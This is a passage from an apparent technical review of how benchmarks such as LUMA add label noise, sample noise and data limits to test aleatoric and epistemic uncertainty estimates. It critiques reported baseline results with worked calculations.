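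This limit is easy to overlook. Benhammou, Kalyan and Kumar (2025) describe LUMA's triplets as "fully aligned" in *Reconstruction-Driven Multimodal Representation Learning for Automated Media Understanding*, and compare them to the synchronized frames, sound and subtitles of a broadcast archive. Their model compresses each modality into 128 numbers and learns to reconstruct all three modalities from a shared code. Clusters of the codes matched the classes closely, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.914 (1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance).

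LUMA's modalities have only the class in common, so class information is all that one modality can contribute to reconstructing another. The result is good evidence that the model can group samples by class, but no evidence that it can match a frame with its own subtitle. The paper also describes the 21,000 training samples as 50 classes of 420 each. They are actually 42 classes of 500, which matches the 42 clusters that gave the paper its best result.

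### Little uncertainty left to study

Bezirganyan and colleagues provide baselines using Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and an evidential method that averages the evidence from each modality. The table gives the deep ensemble's accuracy on data without added uncertainty. The second column of figures applies that accuracy to the 4,200 test samples. The last column gives the highest average entropy possible for a calibrated model with that accuracy, calculated from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory.

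| Modality | Accuracy | Errors in 4,200 samples | Highest average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.387 | 2,575 | 2.94 |
| Audio | 0.912 | 370 | 0.62 |
| Text | 0.973 | 113 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.996 | 17 | 0.04 |

With 42 classes, the entropy could reach 3.74 nats. The fused model can use about 1 per cent of that range while remaining calibrated, and the aleatoric and epistemic estimates have to share that 1 per cent. Using uncertainty to rank the model's errors above its correct answers is not much more informative. With 17 mistakes and 4,183 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.93, which covers both mediocre and excellent methods.

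The images contribute very little to the fused score. If audio and text make their mistakes independently, both are wrong on 0.088 × 0.027 = 0.24 per cent of samples, while the fused model is wrong on 0.4 per cent. A rule that always chose whichever of the two was right would therefore beat the fused model without using the images. No real model knows which source to trust, but the comparison shows how little error is left for the images to correct. A correct fused estimate could therefore stay almost unchanged when the images are blurred.

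The image classifier alone is wrong three times in five before anyone adds noise, and its accuracy does not show how much of that error is aleatoric. *MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) used the 22 largest classes, with about 1,140 training pairs of image and audio in each, and its image network scored 79.1 per cent. Having fewer classes makes the task easier, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, it seems likely that much of the baseline's uncertainty about images is epistemic or comes from the choice of network.

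*MILES* is about training, not uncertainty, and treats LUMA as ordinary multimodal data, but its results show a problem for anyone testing fused estimates. When the researchers trained an ordinary network on images and audio together, the fused accuracy was 98.2 per cent, but the image branch alone reached only 29.8 per cent. The network had learned to rely on the audio and made little use of images that it could have learned to classify.

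Their remedy measures how much each modality adds to the fused accuracy. Using the ordinary network's final scores, with 71.0 per cent for the audio branch, the contributions are

image: (98.2 − 71.0) / 98.2 = 0.28

audio: (98.2 − 29.8) / 98.2 = 0.70

MILES makes this comparison after every pass through the training data. In its best configuration, a difference above 0.2 halves the dominant modality's learning rate for the next pass. The image branch then reached 75.1 per cent accuracy and the fused network 99.7 per cent. Although the two networks' fused scores differ by only 1.5 points, they would be very different subjects for a test of uncertainty. Image noise might barely affect the first network, because it had not learned to use the images.

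The ranking of LUMA's modalities depends on the networks used as well as the data. Images have the lowest baseline accuracy, but Benhammou and colleagues found that images formed by far the clearest clusters, followed by text and then audio. The image features in their study came from a network with a 50-class output layer, while the text and audio features came from general-purpose models.

Researchers have been slow to use LUMA for its intended purpose. Its designers tested discounted belief fusion on five of the older multi-view datasets and left tests on LUMA to future work. *MIND* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025), a study of how to compress multimodal models, used the same 22-class selection of images and audio but none of the uncertainty controls. With its smaller networks, the fused accuracy of an ordinary model fell to 84.7 per cent.

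Weaker networks can keep accuracy below the ceiling, but the uncertainty they add is the kind a better model would remove. To study aleatoric uncertainty in the fused prediction, a designer has to degrade the audio and text until neither alone is enough to identify the class.

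## Label noise and human disagreement as measures of aleatoric uncertainty

Changing labels is the easiest way to add aleatoric uncertainty to a clean dataset, because it needs no new recordings and leaves every input as it was. If a designer picks 30 per cent of clear fox photographs at random and relabels them as badgers, a model cannot learn which label the next fox will carry, however much training data it has. The designer can then calculate the true entropy. But the entropy depends on more than the share of labels that changed, so two benchmarks with the same noise rate can have very different amounts of uncertainty.

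### Three kinds of label noise

Gala divides label noise into three types by what affects the chance of a mistake. Under uniform noise, every sample has the same chance of getting a wrong label, and all the wrong labels are equally likely. Under class-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake and the likely wrong labels vary with the true class. Under sample-dependent noise, the chance varies with the individual input, so a blurred photo of a fox gets a wrong label more often than a sharp one. Most real mistakes are sample-dependent. Uniform noise is the least realistic type and usually reduces accuracy the least.

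A transition matrix describes the first two kinds. Each row represents a true class, and its entries are the shares of that class given each label. Gala's slides show two such matrices for the classes cat, dog, car, dock and rock. In the uniform matrix, every class is labelled correctly 80 per cent of the time and given each wrong label 5 per cent of the time. In the class-dependent matrix, 40 per cent of docks are labelled as rocks, 10 per cent of dogs are labelled as docks, and rocks are always labelled correctly.

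If the five classes are equally common, both matrices have a noise rate of exactly 20 per cent. For photographs whose true class is unambiguous, the uniform matrix gives a label entropy of 0.778 nats. The class-dependent matrix gives an average of 0.543 nats, with values ranging from 0 for rocks to 1.010 for cats.

The gap widens with the number of classes. Suppose a fraction r of the labels changes, and the new label is equally likely to be any of m wrong classes. The entropy is

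H = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r) + r ln m

With r = 0.3, the first two terms add up to 0.611 nats. If all the wrong labels for each class go to one fixed neighbour, m is 1 and the last term is zero. If they spread evenly over the other 41 of LUMA's 42 classes, the last term adds 1.114 nats, for a total of 1.72.

Sample-dependent noise can bring the figure down to zero. Imagine that annotators mislabel every photograph taken at dusk, always in the same way, and that dusk photographs make up 30 per cent of the set. Nearly a third of the labels are wrong, yet the picture predicts the label perfectly, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty about it. A model trained on these labels would be confidently wrong about the animals and entirely right about the labels. Four ways of changing 30 per cent of the labels compare as follows, for a classifier that has learned the noisy labels perfectly and always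 picks the likeliest one:

| How the 30 per cent arises | Average label entropy (nats) | Accuracy on clean test labels | Accuracy on noised test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, to any of 41 other classes | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| At random, to one fixed neighbour | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Half the samples are hard, and 60 per cent of those go to a neighbour | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A recognizable 30 per cent always go to a neighbour | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

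A benchmark with label noise needs to publish the transition matrix, or the noise rule itself if the noise depends on the sample, because a rate such as "30 per cent label noise" does not determine how much uncertainty the benchmark contains.

### Whether the test labels are noisy too

The last two columns of the table show that a benchmark must also state whether it changed the test labels, because a model that misses the uncertainty the designer added can score better on clean ones. In the second row, a model that has learned the noise gives the true class 70 per cent and its neighbour 30. On clean test labels it is right every time at 70 per cent confidence, so it looks badly underconfident, with a log loss of 0.357. A model that ignored the noise and gave the true class 99 per cent would have a log loss of 0.010. On noised test labels the order reverses, with a log loss of 0.611 for the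 model that learned the noise and 1.39 for the other.

When every test sample has the same 30 per cent chance of a wrong label, a perfect model gives them all the same uncertainty. Its AUROC for predicting which of its answers will be marked wrong is then 0.5, no better than guessing. Uniform noise can therefore only test whether estimates rise with the noise level. To test whether a model ranks samples correctly, the benchmark designer has to give some samples noisier labels than others, as the class-dependent matrix does. With that matrix, a good aleatoric estimate should be lowest for rocks and highest for cats.

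Benchmark designers also inherit label noise from existing datasets. Gala lists MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet among the benchmarks in which researchers have found undocumented label errors, including in test sets, and points out that these errors unfairly penalize uncertainty scores as well as accuracy.

### LUMA's nearest-class rule

LUMA's software picks samples to relabel at random, with a probability that the user sets. It converts each one into a list of numbers with a pretrained network (VGG-11 for images, Wav2Vec for audio and BERT for text). It then finds the five nearest samples from each class, averages the five distances, and gives the sample the label of the class with the smallest average. The original class has to be excluded, since it would usually have the smallest average and the label would stay the same.

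In this hybrid scheme, every sample has the same chance of being mislabelled, but the wrong label depends on the sample. A leopard might be labelled a tiger, which is a more realistic annotator error than labelling it as an unrelated object. Each sample has only one possible wrong label, so at a 30 per cent noise rate the entropy is 0.61 nats rather than 1.72, provided the model can predict that wrong label from the input.

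That proviso matters with several modalities, because a photograph of a dog may lie closest to the wolves while a recording of the word "dog" may lie closest to "frog". Suppose the rule used the audio features, and half the recordings of "dog" were nearest to one class and half to another. A model with the recording could in principle reach 0.611 nats. The photograph alone would not show which of the two classes was the likely mistake, so a model with only the photograph could reach at best 0.611 + 0.3 ln 2 = 0.819 nats. The true value of the label noise can therefore differ between subsets of modalities.

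Bezirganyan and colleagues measured how their three baselines responded. The evidential one is Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning (RCML). These are the results for the fused models:

| Fused model | Aleatoric, clean data | Change with label noise | Epistemic, clean data | Change with label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.26 | +122% | 0.78 | +12% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.31 | +115% | 0.82 | +21% |
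| RCML | 1.99 | +65% | 0.43 | +106% |

Ideally, label noise should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic estimate mostly unchanged. Dropout and the ensemble come close to this pattern, but the single-modality networks were less consistent. For text, the aleatoric estimates rose by 81 to 94 per cent and the epistemic estimates hardly changed, but for audio the epistemic estimates rose by about half. The image ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell by 7 per cent. The epistemic figures for dropout and the ensemble also do not measure disagreement between members.

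Swapping labels should raise epistemic uncertainty somewhat, because a noisy label gives a model less information than a clean one. Suppose a model has learned that 30 per cent of fox and badger labels are swapped, and it is given a new kind of animal that must be one or the other. One clean label would show which it is. One noisy "fox" label makes a fox only 70 per cent likely, so the next label is "fox" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The total entropy is 0.680 nats, of which 0.611 is aleatoric. The other 0.069 is epistemic and will shrink as more labels arrive. Anyone who swaps labels to score how well a model separates the two kinds of uncertainty has to allow for this epistemic increase.

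RCML was the only fused model whose aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose by more than half, and an effect of that kind seems too small to explain the increase. The arithmetic of the evidential method suggests a simpler cause, a drop in total evidence, which can raise both estimates. With 42 classes, an epistemic estimate of 0.43 corresponds to about 56 units of evidence, and the estimate of 0.89 after the label noise corresponds to about 5. If all the evidence always went to a single class, this drop would raise the aleatoric estimate from 2.06 to about 3.25 nats, which is close to the reported rise from 1.99 to 3.28.

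These are averages over many samples, so the match is rough. Still, a loss of evidence would be enough to produce both increases, even if the model had not learned that the labels are split between two classes. If it had kept its 56 units of evidence and divided them 70 to 30, the aleatoric estimate would have risen only to about 2.37 and the epistemic estimate would not have changed. RCML's aleatoric estimate on clean data is also far too high to take literally, given that the deep ensemble classifies 99.6 per cent of the clean test samples correctly. RCML's two estimates do rise with label noise, but they rise together, so they are little help in identifying which kind of uncertainty increased.

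### An accuracy that the noise cannot explain

One accuracy figure for these baselines is hard to believe. At 30 per cent label noise, the deep ensemble's fused accuracy falls by 0.849, from 0.996 to about 0.15.

LUMA's rule picks samples at random, so the correct label remains the most likely one for every sample, with a probability of 0.70. An ideal classifier would keep its accuracy on clean test labels and score about 0.70 on noised ones. Less favourable noise could reduce accuracy further, but not this much. The correct label stops being the most likely one only when wrong labels have more than half of a sample's probability. With 30 per cent noise overall, this can happen for at most 60 per cent of the samples. A classifier that had learned the noisy labels perfectly could therefore not fall below 0.40 on clean test labels, or below 0.70 on noised ones.

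Real networks also memorize. Gala describes an early phase of training in which a network learns the clean pattern and a later one in which it also fits the wrong labels. In the extreme case, a network gives each test sample the label of the most similar training sample, even when that label is wrong. If the two samples always share a true class, accuracy is still 0.70 on clean labels and at least 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 on noised ones. If the software instead switched labels separately in each of three modalities, and a single switch was enough to spoil a sample, the fraction of unspoiled samples would be 0.7³, or 0.34.

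The drop in accuracy is unexplained. The true noise rate may have been far above 30 per cent, or the training and test labels may have been mismatched. The figure may also be a reporting error, since an accuracy of 0.849, rather than a fall of 0.849, would be unremarkable on clean test labels. Until the cause is known, the uncertainty estimates from the same runs are hard to interpret, because a model that gets 85 per cent of its answers wrong should be very uncertain, whatever the labels were meant to be.

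Designers need to test a manipulation before using it to test a model. This is easy for label noise because the designer still has the original labels, and can count how many changed in the training and test sets, tabulate which classes they changed to, and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. A reference classifier should then reach roughly the accuracy that the noise implies. If it doesn't, the fault may lie in the data rather than in the method for estimating uncertainty.

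### Real mistakes and real disagreement

Synthetic noise has a known distribution but an artificial pattern. Some datasets instead offer real mistakes together with their corrections. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, 2025) provides human-verified clean labels alongside the real noisy ones for a large text classification task, so researchers can study where the errors fall. A representative selection of established methods for learning from noisy labels failed to handle these errors. Paired labels are of limited use for measuring aleatoric uncertainty, however. They show how often one class is mislabeled as another across the dataset, but for a single text they give only one draw from the label distribution, so the entropy of that distribution remains unknown.

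Mistakes also account for only part of the uncertainty in labels. Gala cites a check of 504 images from a collection of skin-condition photographs, in which a dermatologist judged 3.4 per cent to be wrongly labelled. Another 25.5 per cent were consistent with the label but not clearly diagnostic, so correcting every error in the collection would leave most of its ambiguity in place.

Instead of adding label noise artificially, a benchmark can ask many people to label each input and treat the spread of their answers as an estimate of p(y|x). CIFAR-10H does this for the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, with roughly 50 people's answers for each. ImageNet-ReaL relabels ImageNet's validation photographs using raters' judgments of whether each of several proposed labels applied. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between methods' uncertainty estimates and the entropy of such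 human labels, and found that no method gave highly accurate aleatoric estimates.

Part of that shortfall may come from the human figures, because entropy estimated from a small number of raters is too low on average. If people would split 95 to 5 on a photograph, the true entropy is 0.199 nats, but five raters will all agree 77 per cent of the time, giving an estimate of zero. With 50 raters, that happens 8 per cent of the time. For an even split, the estimate from five raters averages 0.577 nats, compared with a true value of 0.693.

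Careless answers, by contrast, raise the measured entropy. Suppose each rater clicks at random on 5 per cent of the photographs, with ten classes available. An unmistakable picture of a horse then gets a wrong label 4.5 per cent of the time, spread evenly over the other nine classes, and its measured entropy is 0.28 nats. That is higher than the entropy attentive raters would produce for the photograph that divides them 95 to 5. Adding raters does not correct this, since it only makes the estimate of the inflated entropy more precise.

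Disagreement also depends on how the question is asked. Gala reports that ImageNet's annotators gave significantly different answers when selecting the images that show a given class than when choosing the class for a given image. Stricter guidelines reduce disagreement, but partly by forcing annotators into choices they may not consider valid. In ImageNet-ReaL, raters could accept more than one label per image, so their answers are not votes for a single label. If every rater accepts both "sofa" and "studio couch" for the same image, rescaling the two acceptance rates to sum to one gives an entropy of 0.693 nats, even though no rater was unsure.

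A model's aleatoric estimate should describe the process that produced its own training labels. If careful annotators labelled the training set and hurried ones voted on the test set, a model that had learned its training data perfectly would disagree with the votes and score worse as a result. This weakens the comparison with human votes, but a rank correlation is still useful because it depends only on the order of the entropies. A change of annotators is more likely to preserve their order than their size.

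### Probability judgements for sound and video

CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-ReaL cover only photographs. For audio and video, *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) instead collects probabilities directly from people. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University paired videos with claims about ten news events, including the Notre-Dame fire and the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar. Four expert annotators watched each video and rated how likely each claim was to be true, from 0 to 100 per cent, given what the video showed. They could use general knowledge but could not look up the answer. They also marked whether the audio, the visuals or both had informed their judgement. The dataset has 2,526 video-claim pairs.

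Asking raters for a probability takes fewer people than counting votes, because a single rater can express doubt. But it relies on each rater being well calibrated, which Gala warns against assuming. In a study that asked more than 100 people to outline objects in murky underwater images, stated confidence was noisy and depended heavily on prior knowledge. The four annotators of *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* agreed fairly well in a pilot where they judged the same items, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But most of their answers were near 0 or 100 per cent, and high agreement on clear-cut claims is weak evidence of agreement on the doubtful claims that a test of aleatoric uncertainty needs.

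The annotators always saw the full video with its sound, and they marked a judgement "audio only" if the sound alone would have been enough to reach it. The models in the audio test got only the sound. Someone who has just watched a building collapse may find the rumble conclusive, when a listener without the picture would have taken it for a passing lorry. That rater's probability is too extreme for someone who has only the sound, so a model that correctly hedged would score worse. The marking also excludes claims that the sound left open, so the audio test omits much of the ambiguity in audio.

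The data also cannot show how much a second modality reduces uncertainty, because each claim was judged under only one condition. Nobody judged the same claim from the sound alone, the picture alone, and then both.

The set is still informative as a test of models. On claims that needed both sound and picture, Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, had a mean squared error of 0.152 against the human probabilities, a typical error of 39 percentage points. The researchers' own 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.079, or 28 points. On yes-or-no judgements of the same claims, their model was 70.1 per cent accurate, while a version given only the text of the claim was 48.1 per cent accurate, so the evidence improved the model's judgements. The gap was much smaller on audio-only claims, where the full model was 70.2 per cent accurate and the text-only version 61.0 per cent.

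People labelled only the test set. The training labels for sound and video came from larger "teacher" models, each answering five times. The reported error for the best teacher seems too low. Its averaged answers have a mean squared error of 0.0000156 against the human ones, a typical difference of less than half a percentage point, but they fell on the wrong side of 50 per cent for one claim in seven. Most human answers are near 0 or 100, so these two results cannot both hold for individual claims. The mean squared error may compare overall averages instead.

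To measure human disagreement for every subset of modalities, a benchmark's designers would have to show different people the picture alone, the sound alone, and the two together. LUMA matches its modalities only by class, so separate votes on each photograph, recording and text would be enough. With 50 raters for each item, the 4,200 test samples would need 630,000 judgements, somewhat more than CIFAR-10H collected. But multiplying the vote shares to get the combinations would magnify the problem of small samples. A class with no votes in one modality would get a fused probability of zero, however strongly the other two supported it, so the designers would first have to give every class a small minimum share.

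## Noise in the images, sounds and texts themselves

Unlike label noise, sample noise degrades the inputs and leaves the labels unchanged. It imitates faults that occur in practice, such as fogged lenses, traffic that drowns out speech, and typing errors. It is a less precise way to raise aleatoric uncertainty than label noise, because a degraded input can be both less informative and less familiar than a clean one.

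### How LUMA degrades each modality

For images, LUMA's software uses 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for ImageNet-C, a degraded copy of ImageNet's validation photographs. They are Gaussian, shot and impulse noise; defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur; snow, frost and fog; changes of brightness and contrast; elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five preset severity levels, which need not be evenly spaced. In the copy of the code that comes with YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, Gaussian noise for 64-pixel images has standard deviations of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the noise doubles from level 1 to level 2 but increases by only a fifth from level 4 to level 5.

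For audio, the software mixes in background sounds from ESC-50, a collection of environmental recordings such as rain and barking dogs. The user sets the lowest and highest signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

ratio = 10 log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the background)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the speech and the background are equally powerful. The speech has twice the power of the background at 3 decibels and about three times at 5 decibels.

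Text has seven kinds of noise. Three imitate ordinary mistakes: hitting a neighbouring key, misreading a scanned page, and making a common spelling error. Two insert, replace or delete characters or words at random. The sixth swaps words for their antonyms, and the seventh, back-translation, translates a passage into another language and then back into English.

The user can also choose what proportion of the recordings to corrupt, which affects how to interpret the average uncertainty. If noise adds 0.4 nats to a quarter of the samples and nothing to the rest, the average rises by only 0.1 nats. If the benchmark records which samples it corrupted, researchers can compare the two groups directly.

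### One blurred photograph, two experiments

If a photograph from the nature reserve is so blurred that a fox and a badger are equally likely, how a good classifier should respond depends on the photographs it trained on.

In the first experiment, the training set contains thousands of photographs with the same blur, half of which show foxes. Every member of an ensemble outputs (0.5, 0.5), so all 0.693 nats of predictive entropy correctly count as aleatoric.

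In the second case, all the training photographs are sharp, and the blur comes from a lens that fogged up afterwards. The animal is just as hard to identify, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is still 0.693. But the members were never trained on blurred photographs, so one might output (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9), which gives an aleatoric estimate of 0.325 and an epistemic estimate of 0.368. The epistemic estimate should rise here, but the aleatoric estimate is too low. That error is understandable, since the model had no examples from which to learn how much information this blur destroys.

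If the blur is mild enough that a zoologist could still name the animal with certainty, the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Any uncertainty in the second experiment is then epistemic, because training on blurred photographs would remove it. Some of the 15 corruptions nearly always leave enough detail to identify the subject. Slightly brightening a photograph, for example, loses almost nothing except where pixels reach pure white, but heavy pixelation permanently removes detail.

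| Where the blur occurs | Aleatoric uncertainty about the test photograph | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test | Rises if the blur hides the animal | Stays low, given enough blurred training photographs |
| Test only | Rises by the same amount | Rises as well |
| Training only | Unchanged, because the test photograph is sharp | May rise, because the model has fewer sharp examples to learn from |

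Besides the severity level, a benchmark's description of sample noise therefore has to include whether the noise is in the training set, the test set or both, and how common it is in each.

### The same corruptions under different names

LUMA's designers call these corruptions sample noise and expect them to affect both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues instead used ImageNet-C as out-of-distribution data. They mixed equal numbers of clean photographs and photographs corrupted at severity two, which reduced accuracy by 27 per cent, and measured whether uncertainty estimates were higher for the corrupted ones. They treated this as a test of epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) calls Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 photographs "covariate shift", meaning a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays the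 same.

How a benchmark labels the uncertainty caused by corruption affects which estimate gets credit for detecting it. If corruption at severity two hides some of the objects, an estimator that tracked only aleatoric uncertainty would also tend to give corrupted photographs higher scores, and would therefore beat the 0.5 AUROC of guessing on a test meant for epistemic estimates. Familiarity with the corruptions also matters. The method that did best in that test had trained on them, and its advantage vanished at severity three.

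De Jong and colleagues avoid input noise when they want to change only aleatoric uncertainty. They argue that nobody can tell whether corrupting the training data makes the relation between input and label more random, which raises aleatoric uncertainty, or only more complicated, which raises epistemic uncertainty. Frosted-glass blur, for example, scatters nearby pixels, so a network might need many more examples to recognize a fox, even if the fox is still recognizable.

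De Jong and colleagues also reject corrupting only the test data as a way to change epistemic uncertainty alone. Corruptions such as JPEG artefacts occur naturally, so a network may already have learned from its training photographs that blocky pictures are ambiguous. Its aleatoric estimate would then rightly rise. They think it is impossible to guarantee that a corruption has no connection to the training data.

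Their alternative is label noise. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also uses it, replacing 10 to 50 per cent of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. A result in the covariate-shift paper supports this choice. Swapping a growing share of CIFAR-10's cat and dog labels, up to half, lowered accuracy and raised the average aleatoric estimate, while the epistemic estimate stayed about constant.

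The objection holds for realistic corruptions, but a designer can guarantee the effect of some simpler input noise. For example, a designer could add plain grey rectangles to both the training and the test images, with labels drawn uniformly from LUMA's 42 classes. A grey rectangle contains no information about its label, so the label's entropy given a rectangle is exactly ln 42, or about 3.74 nats, and a network needs few examples to learn to recognize one. Adding the rectangles as extra samples, instead of painting over existing photographs, keeps the amount of useful training data the same. The rectangles are unrealistic, but they would show whether an aleatoric estimate responds to missing information in the input.

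For realistic corruptions, a designer can approximate the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by training on a growing number of corrupted samples. The part of the loss that disappears was epistemic, and the rest is an upper limit on the aleatoric uncertainty.

### What happened to LUMA's baselines

LUMA's designers measured how their baselines' uncertainty changed when they added sample noise. (The text of their paper has a downward arrow beside "sample noise" where the results table has an upward one. The text describes the noise as increased, so the downward arrow seems to be a misprint.) The changes are relative to clean data:

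| Model | Modality | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Image | +4% | +2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Audio | +23% | +14% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Text | +65% | −2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Fused | +59% | +10% |
| Deep ensemble | Image | −18% | −3% |
| Deep ensemble | Audio | +70% | +34% |
| Deep ensemble | Text | +62% | −7% |
| Deep ensemble | Fused | +46% | +6% |
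| RCML | Fused | +36% | +58% |

For text, only aleatoric uncertainty appears to have changed, as one would expect if the networks had been trained on many misspelt passages. For audio, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose. This is weak evidence that the ensemble members disagreed more about noisy recordings, because LUMA's epistemic figures for ensembles do not measure disagreement.

The fused models disagree about what kind of uncertainty the noise added. Dropout and the ensemble attribute it mostly to aleatoric uncertainty, and RCML attributes more to epistemic. Nobody knows the true split, so the table can't show which is right. But a comparison with label noise is revealing. *Not Just How Much, But Where* divides the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one, and applies this ratio to label noise, where it should be close to zero.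 Here it is for both kinds of noise in LUMA's fused models:

| Fused model | Ratio under label noise | Ratio under sample noise |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| RCML | 1.64 | 1.61 |

If sample noise adds epistemic uncertainty and label noise adds hardly any, a method that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty should have a clearly higher ratio under sample noise than under label noise. Dropout's ratio rises a little, the ensemble's falls, and RCML's barely changes. The ratio depends far more on the method than on the noise.

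A loss of evidence again explains the pattern for RCML. The average evidence fell to about 20 units, which would raise the aleatoric estimate to about 2.82 nats by the same arithmetic as for label noise. The reported figure was 2.71 nats.

Image accuracy unexpectedly rose by 0.019 after the noise was added, or about 80 more correct answers in 4,200. This could be chance. With accuracy near 0.39, results on two independent test sets of that size would differ by at least this much about one time in fourteen, and retraining a network adds further variation. If the software also corrupted the training images, the noise may have helped, since engineers often deliberately distort training images to stop a network from memorizing them.

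Either way, the ensemble's lower uncertainty about images may be justified, since a model that becomes slightly more accurate has some reason to become more confident. The manipulation failed to make the images harder to classify, so these results provide little evidence about how either method responds to degraded images.

### Matching the strength of the noise

Comparing how well a model copes with degraded images and degraded audio requires degrading both equally. LUMA's settings do not help with this because they have no common unit. Images use severity 4, audio uses a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 to 5 decibels, and text uses a spelling-error rate. Even among images, severity 4 is not the same amount of degradation for blur as for fog.

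The easiest way to match noise across modalities is to adjust each kind until a classifier for that modality loses the same amount of accuracy. But equal losses are hard to compare when the original error rates differ. If LUMA's image and text ensembles each lost ten percentage points of accuracy, the image error rate would rise from 61.3 to 71.3 per cent, while the text error rate would rise from 2.7 to 12.7 per cent, nearly five times as high. Accuracy also falls when noise is unfamiliar to the classifier, even if it removes no information needed for classification, so this method can match a loss of information in one modality with a lack of training in another.

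Matching noise levels by human error avoids dependence on any one network. The designer would adjust the noise until people misidentified, say, a quarter of the samples in each modality. However, people are used to misspelt words and noisy rooms but have almost no practice with photographs 32 pixels wide. They may also miss clues that a network can use. The method also requires many human judgements, since even 400 at one setting leave a margin of error of about four percentage points.

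The third option is to match the information lost about the label, measured by the rise in average label entropy. In a hypothetical example, 42 equally common classes are unmistakable before noise is added, and an ideal classifier makes the best possible use of what remains. Blur makes each image 80 per cent likely to show its true class and 20 per cent likely to show one look-alike. Background sound leaves the true word 80 per cent likely and spreads the remaining 20 per cent over the other 41. Typing errors make about a fifth of the texts unreadable and leave the others intact. The human error rates below are invented, but none is lower than the ideal classifier's, since people can't beat it.

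| Noise | Best possible accuracy | Human error | Information lost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | 0.80 | 35% | 0.50 |
| Background sound | 0.80 | 22% | 1.24 |
| Unreadable texts | 0.80 | 25% | 0.77 |

The three types of noise are equally strong when measured by accuracy, but the image noise is strongest when measured by human error and the audio noise is strongest when measured by information. To match the audio noise to the blur's 0.50 nats, the designer would have to turn the background down until the best possible accuracy reached 0.93.

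Information loss seems the best basis for a benchmark of aleatoric uncertainty because it has the same unit as the uncertainty being tested, but it is hard to estimate. One way to estimate it is to train one classifier on clean data and another on corrupted data, then subtract the first one's log loss from the second's. The difference is reliable only if both classifiers learned nearly all they could from their data, or fell short by about the same amount. That is a strong assumption for LUMA's images, given how weak the baseline is on clean data. A designer would first need a much stronger image network, and could use accuracy and a small human study as checks.

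### When noise changes the meaning

Antonym swaps should be treated separately from other text noise because they can change what a passage means while leaving it readable, whereas typing errors make it harder to read. For a classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, changing "a good film" to "a bad film" reverses the correct label. If the software does this to 30 per cent of the reviews but keeps the original labels, and the two kinds of review are equally common, then 30 per cent of the reviews that now praise a film are labelled "unfavourable". The label entropy is 0.611 nats, the same as for swapping 30 per cent of the labels directly.

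The effect is less predictable in LUMA, where the texts describe objects and animals. "Foxes hunt at night" still identifies a fox if "night" becomes "day". But the same kind of swap could turn a description of a badger with short legs and a broad body into a passable description of a deer. Paired with an unchanged photograph of a badger, that text would create a conflict between modalities.

Other settings can occasionally do the same. Changing one letter at random can turn "bear" into "pear", and a barking dog from ESC-50 behind the spoken word "cat" adds evidence for another class as well as masking the speech. Designers can find these accidents by checking a sample of the output. Antonym swaps change meaning by design, so designers should offer them as a separate manipulation and have people relabel the altered texts.

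## Limiting the amount and diversity of training data to raise epistemic uncertainty

A benchmark designer can raise epistemic uncertainty by withholding part of the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. Suppose the nature reserve has 5,000 photographs of foxes. The designer could train one classifier on 50 chosen at random, another on 500 that all show foxes standing side-on in daylight, and a third on 500 that cover every pose and hour but include no cubs. Each classifier learns less about foxes than one trained on the full set, but the photographs with high epistemic uncertainty should differ among the three.

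| What the designer withholds | Where epistemic uncertainty should rise | Where it should stay level or fall |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: fewer samples, same range | Everywhere, and most where examples were already rare | Nowhere |
| Diversity: same number, narrower range | Foxes at night or at odd angles | Side-on foxes in daylight, which now have more examples |
| Coverage: one subgroup missing | Cubs | Adult foxes |

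The amount of training data depends on what counts as one sample. *JUCAL* gives the example of a path measured at several points. If each measurement counts as a training observation, any uncertainty that more frequent measurements would remove is epistemic. Similarly, if a trail camera takes ten frames whenever a fox walks past, 500 photographs may record only 50 visits, and the extra frames increase the number of images but add hardly any diversity.

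### Fewer samples

For simple Bayesian models whose parameters the data can determine, epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training samples. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) point out that this guarantee does not hold for networks with far more weights than the data can determine. They still found that estimated uncertainties followed predictable curves as N grew, in both vision and language tasks.

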